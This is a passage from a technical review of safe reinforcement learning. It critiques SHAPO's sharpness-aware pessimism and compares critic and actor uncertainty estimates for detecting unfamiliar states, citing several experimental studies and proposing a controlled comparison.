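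The Gaussian example, in which rare unsafe actions gain influence, perturbs the policy separately for each action instead of once per batch. Mani and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that the overall gradient is an average over states, so a single term can be studied alone. That is true of the ordinary gradient, but the perturbation depends on the whole average.

Their defence works best where the network can change its behaviour in one place without affecting others. Suppose one step in a batch of 1,000 comes from the stairwell, and on that step the robot takes a disastrous action three standard deviations from the mean. The action's advantage is so negative that the gradient at the stairwell is 100 times as large as elsewhere. With δ_Down = 0.0001, the mean action shifts by 0.43 standard deviations at the stairwell and by 0.004 elsewhere. The gradient from the disastrous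 action then grows from 3.0 to 8.4 per unit of advantage, a much larger effect than in the one-parameter example at the same setting. A recorded disaster can therefore have a strong influence, but because the loss was large, regardless of how many times the robot had passed the stairwell.

### What δ_Down = 0.0001 implies

The formula δ_Down = z²/(2n) gives the most common setting a meaning only for a particular n. For the 5% quantile, z is −1.645 and

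n = 1.645² / (2 × 0.0001) ≈ 13,500

independent samples. Training on PointGoal1 lasts 10 million steps. If every step counts, |z| at the end is √(2 × 10,000,000 × 0.0001), or about 45. A normal distribution puts a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴³⁶ beyond 45 standard deviations, so no one would describe such a policy as a plausible alternative to the current one. If only one step in 1,000 counts as independent, the same setting corresponds to the 8% quantile. The interpretation depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can estimate well.

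Either δ_Down or the quantile α can stay fixed during training, but not both:

| Independent samples | Quantile if δ_Down = 0.0001 | δ_Down for a fixed 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.00135 |
| 13,500 | 5% | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 0.0000135 |
| 10 million | about 10⁻⁴³⁶ | 0.000000135 |

As evidence accumulates, the posterior narrows, and the perturbation that corresponds to a fixed quantile shrinks. If δ_Down is fixed, the perturbed policy stays equally far from the unperturbed one, so the agent becomes more and more pessimistic relative to the posterior.

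Mani and colleagues consider this desirable. They argue that low pessimism at the beginning keeps the agent from becoming too conservative to explore, and that higher pessimism later guards against the remaining uncertainty. They also point out that there are fewer independent samples than steps, so a fixed quantile could shrink the perturbation to almost nothing too early. They think uncertainty persists in reinforcement learning because the agent sees only part of the situation, the learning problem keeps changing and some states remain unexplored.

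The second argument is a good reason not to shrink the perturbation in proportion to 1/n, but it supports keeping caution roughly constant, not increasing it with experience. The argument about early exploration conflicts with the purpose of the method, because the agent knows least at the beginning, so cautious updates should matter most then. Less caution may help the agent learn faster, but that choice trades safety for speed and does not follow from the amount of uncertainty.

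Their comparison of the two schedules raises a further doubt. On PointGoal1, with n set to the number of steps so far, both schedules improved on PIDLag, and quantiles of 1% and 40% both worked well. For the 40% quantile, δ_Down is 0.032/n. After 3,200 steps, or 0.03% of training, it is below 0.00001, the smallest value in their search for the best fixed setting. After a million steps, the perturbation would change the gradient in the one-parameter example by less than 0.1% for an unsafe action of size 3.

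But Mani and colleagues report that a very small δ_Down makes SHAPO behave like its baseline, so it is hard to attribute the good result at 40% to pessimism. The sharpness-aware training of the critic may have contributed, since it raised reward when they used it alone, though it did not improve safety. Differences between random seeds may also explain the result.

### The dispute over flat minima

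Researchers on image classification have argued for years about what sharpness means. One traditional reason for preferring flat minima is that they take less precision to describe and so represent simpler solutions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) recounts how Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that the simplest measures of flatness can change even when the network's function does not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Making w₁ ten times larger and w₂ ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged, but makes the curvature of the loss in w₂ 100 times larger. SHAPO largely avoids this problem because it measures distance by the KL divergence, which depends only on the policy's behaviour.

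Other findings also apply to measures that are immune to such rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without common techniques against overfitting, including SAM. The networks trained with these techniques often ended in sharper minima, yet they tended to be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to corrupted images. In small artificial problems, tighter boundaries between the classes made the solution sharper even when the network classified all new examples correctly. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. Among networks trained without these techniques, however, flatter ones still had smaller gaps between training and test performance.

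SAM may also fail to find flat solutions. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, even in convex problems, which have no misleading local minima. SAM can also generalise poorly in these problems.

Like a classifier with a tight boundary, a policy that drives a robot through a narrow doorway is sharp because the task requires precision, even when the agent has plenty of data. After 10,000 successful passes, a slight change in steering would still cause a collision.

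Measured sharpness also depends on how it is defined. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares how far one can perturb a policy's weights before the policy fails at its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn from the returns of randomly perturbed copies, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did. The ratio depended on how much loss of performance counted as failure and how many perturbed copies had to fail.

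### Sharpness-aware training of language models

*Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. The model writes six answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This needs no critic. As a known side effect, the model concentrates on a few familiar solution paths, so it does better with a single attempt but may solve fewer problems with hundreds.

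The paper's experiments measure both. The figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | One attempt, ordinary training | One attempt, with SAM | 256 attempts, ordinary training | 256 attempts, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |

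SAM preserved more variety with little loss of accuracy, although each result comes from only three runs and the 95% intervals at 256 attempts overlap for all three models. SAM did find a flatter region on the 1.5-billion-weight model, where random noise in the weights raised the loss by 0.06 after training with SAM, compared with 0.44 after ordinary training. Computing the additional gradient made a SAM step only 0.43% longer than an ordinary one on the largest model, and the program used SAM only on every fifth or tenth step.

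These results show that sharpness-aware updates work in networks far larger than a robot's actor. The study did not test the Bayesian reading, because it did not compare sharpness with the amount of training data or with any other measure of uncertainty. The results also provide little evidence about safe exploration, since a wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no harm.

In *Flat-RLVR*, rare correct answers kept more of their probability than in ordinary training, whereas in SHAPO's Gaussian example a rare successful action has less influence than in ordinary training. According to the analysis in *Flat-RLVR*, how well rare answers keep their probability depends on how the perturbation for the whole group interacts with each answer. The two methods and settings differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that one cannot predict the effect on rare events from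 a single action.

### SHAPO without the Bayesian reading

Without the posterior, SHAPO is a form of robust optimisation. It favours policies whose performance, as estimated from the recorded data, does not drop much when their behaviour changes slightly. This is sensible during training because every policy is about to change, and Rahn and colleagues found that a single update can make a good policy fail. But SHAPO protects only against small changes. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so an update with δ_Up = 0.01 can move the policy ten times as far as a perturbation with δ_Down = 0.0001.

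*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) makes this more modest kind of claim for language models. Its method optimizes for high reward throughout a KL neighbourhood of the policy, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. The neighbourhood represents future changes to the policy, and the argument doesn't need a probability distribution over the weights.

One could also claim robustness to disturbed actions, but this requires further assumptions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes, among other things, that reward changes smoothly with the action. This may not hold at the edge of a stairwell, where a centimetre can separate a safe pass from a fall.

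Mani and colleagues' comparisons with the baselines are evidence that SHAPO can reduce accidents, whether or not the Bayesian reading is correct. Without that reading, however, δ_Down is an ordinary setting to tune, and a designer has no grounds for treating low sharpness as a sign that the agent has had enough experience. One could test the reading directly by training copies of a policy on different amounts of experience, then checking whether gᵀF⁻¹g falls as experience grows and whether the perturbation changes behaviour most where separately trained actors disagree. Mani and colleagues measured rewards, costs and falls, but did not run such a test.

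## Direct comparisons of the two sides

Few studies measure uncertainty in both the actor and the critic of one agent. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, did so in agents trained with PPO, using four methods: ensembles, dropout, Masksembles (which uses fixed, overlapping masks) and dropconnect (which switches off single weights instead of whole units). Each method gave four predictions per state from each network. The critic's uncertainty was the standard deviation of its four values, and the actor's was the standard deviation of its four outputs for each action, averaged over the actions.

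### Recognising unfamiliar states

The agents did not use these uncertainties while learning. After training, Bykovets and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher in unfamiliar states. They created such states for four simulated robots by changing gravity and friction or enlarging the limbs. For four Atari games, they used scenes from human play at levels the agents had never reached.

The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar states have uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones have 2.5 and 4. The unfamiliar state has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the agent is more confident in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

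The table shows averages over the eight environments, along with the reward on the four-legged Ant robot:

| Method | ROC-AUC, critic | ROC-AUC, actor | Reward on Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | – | – | 5,190 |
| Masksembles | 0.77 | 0.77 | 4,885 |
| Dropout | 0.61 | 0.62 | 2,471 |
| Dropconnect | 0.64 | 0.56 | 1,611 |
| Ensembles | 0.61 | 0.63 | 989 |

With Masksembles, the critic did better than the actor in five environments, worse in two and the same in one. Most of the differences were small, and each result comes from only three training runs. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice between critic and actor. Dropout was worse than guessing on Ant, with 0.31 for the critic and 0.43 for the actor, so anyone relying on it would have been falsely reassured about a robot whose body or surroundings had changed.

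Even 0.77 is too low for a reliable alarm. If the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar states follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar states flags only about 27% of unfamiliar ones. A robot that makes ten decisions per second would then raise a false alarm every two seconds on average in familiar states.

The actor's uncertainty has to be measured by disagreement between sub-models, because a single policy can act randomly without being uncertain. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier et al., 2020) proposed detecting unfamiliar states by the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. But a well-trained policy may also choose at random between two equally good routes. In Bykovets and colleagues' Atari tests, entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

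The tests mostly used settings tuned for ordinary PPO, which put all four methods at a disadvantage. In a separate search over 190 settings per method, Masksembles still had the most settings that combined good reward with good detection of unfamiliar states. None of these tests counted accidents, and an unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous.

### Why the ensembles failed

Ensembles did poorly here, although they often give the best uncertainty estimates in supervised learning. Bykovets and colleagues attribute the poor result to shared data. Each of the four actors controlled its own copies of the simulator, but all four trained on the pooled experience. Three quarters of each actor's data therefore came from other policies, but PPO is designed for data from the current policy. Masksembles pools data too, but its sub-models share many of their weights, so they behave more alike.

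When the members were trained separately on the swimming robot, single members earned an average reward of 171, close to ordinary PPO's 179, but averaging their actions reduced it to 0.4. Two policies that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can both be good even though their average hits it. The critics' disagreement also became useless as a warning, with ROC-AUC values between 0.16 and 0.34 in the four environments tested. Each critic predicted the return of a different policy, so they could disagree in a familiar state even if all were right.

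Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, found that off-policy learning does not remove the difficulty. They trained ensembles of ten agents that shared all their data, and the individual members did worse than an agent trained alone in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four robot tasks.

To test why individual ensemble members do worse than single agents, one experiment trained two agents on identical batches, with one agent generating 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that generated 10% did much worse than the other, by about as much as ensemble members trail single agents. Letting the members vote on each action, or averaging their actions, often recovered the loss. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual members but reduced the benefit of combining them.

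Both studies gave every ensemble member its own policy. Most of the critic-side methods in earlier sections train several critics for one actor, so all the critics evaluate the same policy on the same data. The reward of 989 on Ant is therefore a reason for caution about ensembles of actors, but it is little evidence about ensembles of critics in on-policy training. Van der Vaart and colleagues, for example, used several critics with PPO without greatly harming learning.

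### Unfamiliar states and difficult states

Disagreement among actors and a critic's prediction can warn of different problems. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tested both in *ThriftyDAgger*, using a robot that learned by imitation to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot handed control to a person if an ensemble of actors disagreed about the action or if a critic predicted a low chance of success.

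| Reason for asking | Success alone after training | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Actors disagree | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Critic predicts failure | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Placing the ring is hard even when the robot has seen many demonstrations of it. The actors may agree on the action, but a small error can still wedge the ring against the cylinder, and only the critic can detect that risk. However, the critic's predictions are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Hoque and colleagues rely on them only where the actors agree.

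Part of the improvement may have come from additional teaching. During training, the person took an average of 44 actions per successful episode with both triggers, compared with 35 when only the critic could trigger help and 8 when only the actors could. The critic's signal was also its predicted probability of success, not its uncertainty, so the experiment does not compare epistemic uncertainty in the critic and the actors.

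Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used dropout to measure epistemic uncertainty in both networks of a PPO agent that drives simulated cars. The critic's part is again a standard deviation. The actor's part is

entropy of the average policy − average entropy of the separate policies

If one pass through the network always turns left and another always turns right, their average has an entropy of 0.69 and each separate policy has an entropy of zero, so the uncertainty is 0.69. If both passes choose left or right with equal probability, the two terms cancel and the uncertainty is zero, so this formula, unlike plain entropy, does not count the policy's randomness as uncertainty.

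The sum of the critic's and the actor's uncertainty helped predict which drives would fail. Among 113,000 simulated drives, 1.0% of those in the least uncertain tenth ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish, compared with 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth. But Marvi and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, and the sum depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make the critic's part ten times as large without changing the actor's.

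They also used the uncertainty in training, by rewarding half of the cars for increasing their neighbours' uncertainty. This gave the other cars practice in difficult traffic, and the share that reached their goal without a collision rose from 99.29% to 99.41%. Dropout without this scheme had lowered it to 98.50%. However, the overall collision rate was 2.25%, slightly higher than the 1.92% with ordinary PPO. Deliberately creating difficult situations is also acceptable only in a simulator.

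### Perturbing the actor or the critic

SHAPO is closer to the question of safe learning, because its experiments measured cost during training. Mani and colleagues perturbed only the actor, only the critic, or both in the navigation tasks PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Perturbing the actor clearly lowered the cost rate. Perturbing only the critic increased the reward but did not make training safer, and it sometimes raised the cost. Perturbing both gave the best overall results.

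The two perturbations do different things, so this result is not clearly a win for actor-side uncertainty. The actor's perturbation is pessimistic because it selects the nearby policy with the lowest predicted performance. The critic's perturbation selects the nearby weights with the largest squared prediction error. Suppose the target for a predicted cost is 5. If the critic predicts 6, the perturbation might raise the prediction to 6.1, and if the critic predicts 4, it might lower the prediction to 3.9. In both cases the next update pulls the prediction towards 5 with a strength of 1.1 instead of 1, whereas a pessimistic cost critic would be trained towards a number above 5.

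According to Mani and colleagues, this symmetry is why perturbing the critic does not make the agent risk-averse. Their test shows that whether sharpness-aware training improves safety depends on where it is applied. The test does not compare SHAPO with a critic that is cautious where data are scarce, and none of the four baseline algorithms had such a critic. The two perturbations were also limited by different measures of distance, KL divergence for the actor and Euclidean distance for the critic.

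A closer counterpart would perturb the cost critic's weights towards a higher predicted cost. Let g now be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the critic's weights, and let M be the matrix that the Uncertain Safety Critic builds from a batch of such gradients. Among changes ε with εᵀMε ≤ k², the largest increase in predicted cost is approximately

k √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The expression under the root is that method's influence score. In the earlier example with 63 samples from the corridor and one from the stairwell, the scores were 1/63 and 1, so the predicted cost would rise by 0.13k in the corridor and k in the stairwell. This perturbation would make the critic most cautious where the batch has the least data, which SHAPO does not do for the actor.

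### What each side offers in use

A critic can score every state and action, and a filter, a recovery policy or a human supervisor can use that score before the robot acts. For example, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hands control of a real robot arm to a recovery policy when the predicted value has stopped rising for some time. Over five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. The trigger responds to a lack of progress rather than to epistemic uncertainty, but an uncertainty score could trigger the handover in the same way.

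SHAPO makes the next policy safer on average, but it gives no such warning, so it cannot signal the robot to stop at the stairwell. One could score each state by how much SHAPO's perturbation changes the policy there. However, the change tends to be largest where a recorded action had a very bad outcome, so a hazard the robot has never experienced might get a low score. Disagreement among several actors can provide a warning, but using several actors brings the training problems described above.

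The choice between critic and actor uncertainty also depends on whether the agent learns on-policy or off-policy. SHAPO's surrogate and Fisher matrix describe the current policy, so they suit on-policy algorithms. In an off-policy method such as soft actor-critic, the actor's objective is the critic's prediction. The search for the worst nearby policy then relies on that prediction, so it misses any danger the prediction leaves out.

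Another advantage of off-policy critics is that they keep learning from stored accidents. Bykovets and colleagues argue that an on-policy agent's networks forget states from early in training once the policy stops visiting them. If a robot has avoided a stairwell for a thousand updates, its critic may no longer predict the danger correctly, so its uncertainty there should rise again.

Off-policy agents with several actors may still take their uncertainty from the critics. In *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) train several actors and several critics. They use the critics' disagreement to guide exploration and propose using it as a warning after deployment. Because all the critics learn from a shared target, their disagreement can show that an action is new but not that its later consequences are unknown.

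Computing time is rarely the deciding factor between the critic and the actor when the networks are small. SHAPO lengthened training by 18% in the one task timed and adds no time to each decision. Critics take longer if they have to make many predictions one after another. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025), dropout with 1,000 passes took eight times as long as ten critics evaluated in parallel, and the agent also learned more slowly. A filter must evaluate its critics before every action, but critics used only in the training objective are not needed when the robot acts.

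The two approaches can be combined, because the advantages in SHAPO's objective could come from a pessimistic cost critic. Adding a filter is harder. If the actor proposes a dangerous shortcut half the time and the filter always replaces it with a detour, the recorded data contain no shortcuts or accidents. The actor then gets no direct evidence against its proposal, and SHAPO's perturbation cannot reveal the danger. The designer could record which proposals the filter blocked and assign a cost to each one, but the actor's training would then depend on the same critic as the filter.

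### A fair test

A fair comparison would start from one algorithm, such as TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and change one thing at a time. It would need six versions:

- the unchanged algorithm;
- several cost critics for one actor, with a penalty for their disagreement;
- SHAPO for the actor, with an ordinary critic;
- both changes together;
- a constant penalty in place of the critics' disagreement;
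- a random perturbation of the actor, with the same KL divergence as SHAPO's.

The last two are controls. The constant penalty repeats Kahn and colleagues' check on their uncertainty estimate, and the random perturbation would test whether SHAPO's pessimistic direction matters or any perturbation of the weights would help.

The critic's pessimism must also be able to reach the actor. On-policy algorithms usually calculate advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which combines observed costs with the critic's predictions. A setting h between 0 and 1 determines how much weight later steps get. If the designer adds a margin U(s) to the predicted cost of every state, the cost advantage of an action that leads to state s′ rises by

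γ(1 − h) U(s′)

plus smaller amounts from later states and a term that is the same for every action. In the earlier example, the pessimistic margin at the stairwell was 4.2. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 4.2 to the advantage if h = 0, but only 0.2 if h = 0.95, a common setting. With h = 1 it has no effect on the choice of action, so a test could wrongly conclude that pessimistic critics are useless. Adding the uncertainty to the cost of each step, as Wendl and colleagues do with their model's uncertainty, avoids this problem.

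All versions should collect the same number of steps, and any that need less computation should be allowed to use what is left over, for example to train more on each batch. Each version should also get the same number of tuning runs, including the unchanged algorithm, which got no additional tuning in SHAPO's experiments. More pessimism usually improves safety but lowers reward, so the test should compare accidents at equal reward over a range of settings. Tuning and the final comparison should use separate tasks. Tuning on a real robot also causes accidents, so a setting that works across tasks is valuable in itself.

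The comparison also needs enough runs to detect a difference. Suppose the total number of falls varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean. Detecting a true reduction of 20% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would then take about 35 runs per version. With five runs, the number Mani and colleagues used, the reduction would have to be about 50% to be detected as reliably. At 100 minutes per run, running six versions 35 times each would take about 15 days per task on one ten-core machine, not counting tuning.

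The result would hold only for on-policy learning. Researchers would have to repeat the test with an off-policy algorithm.
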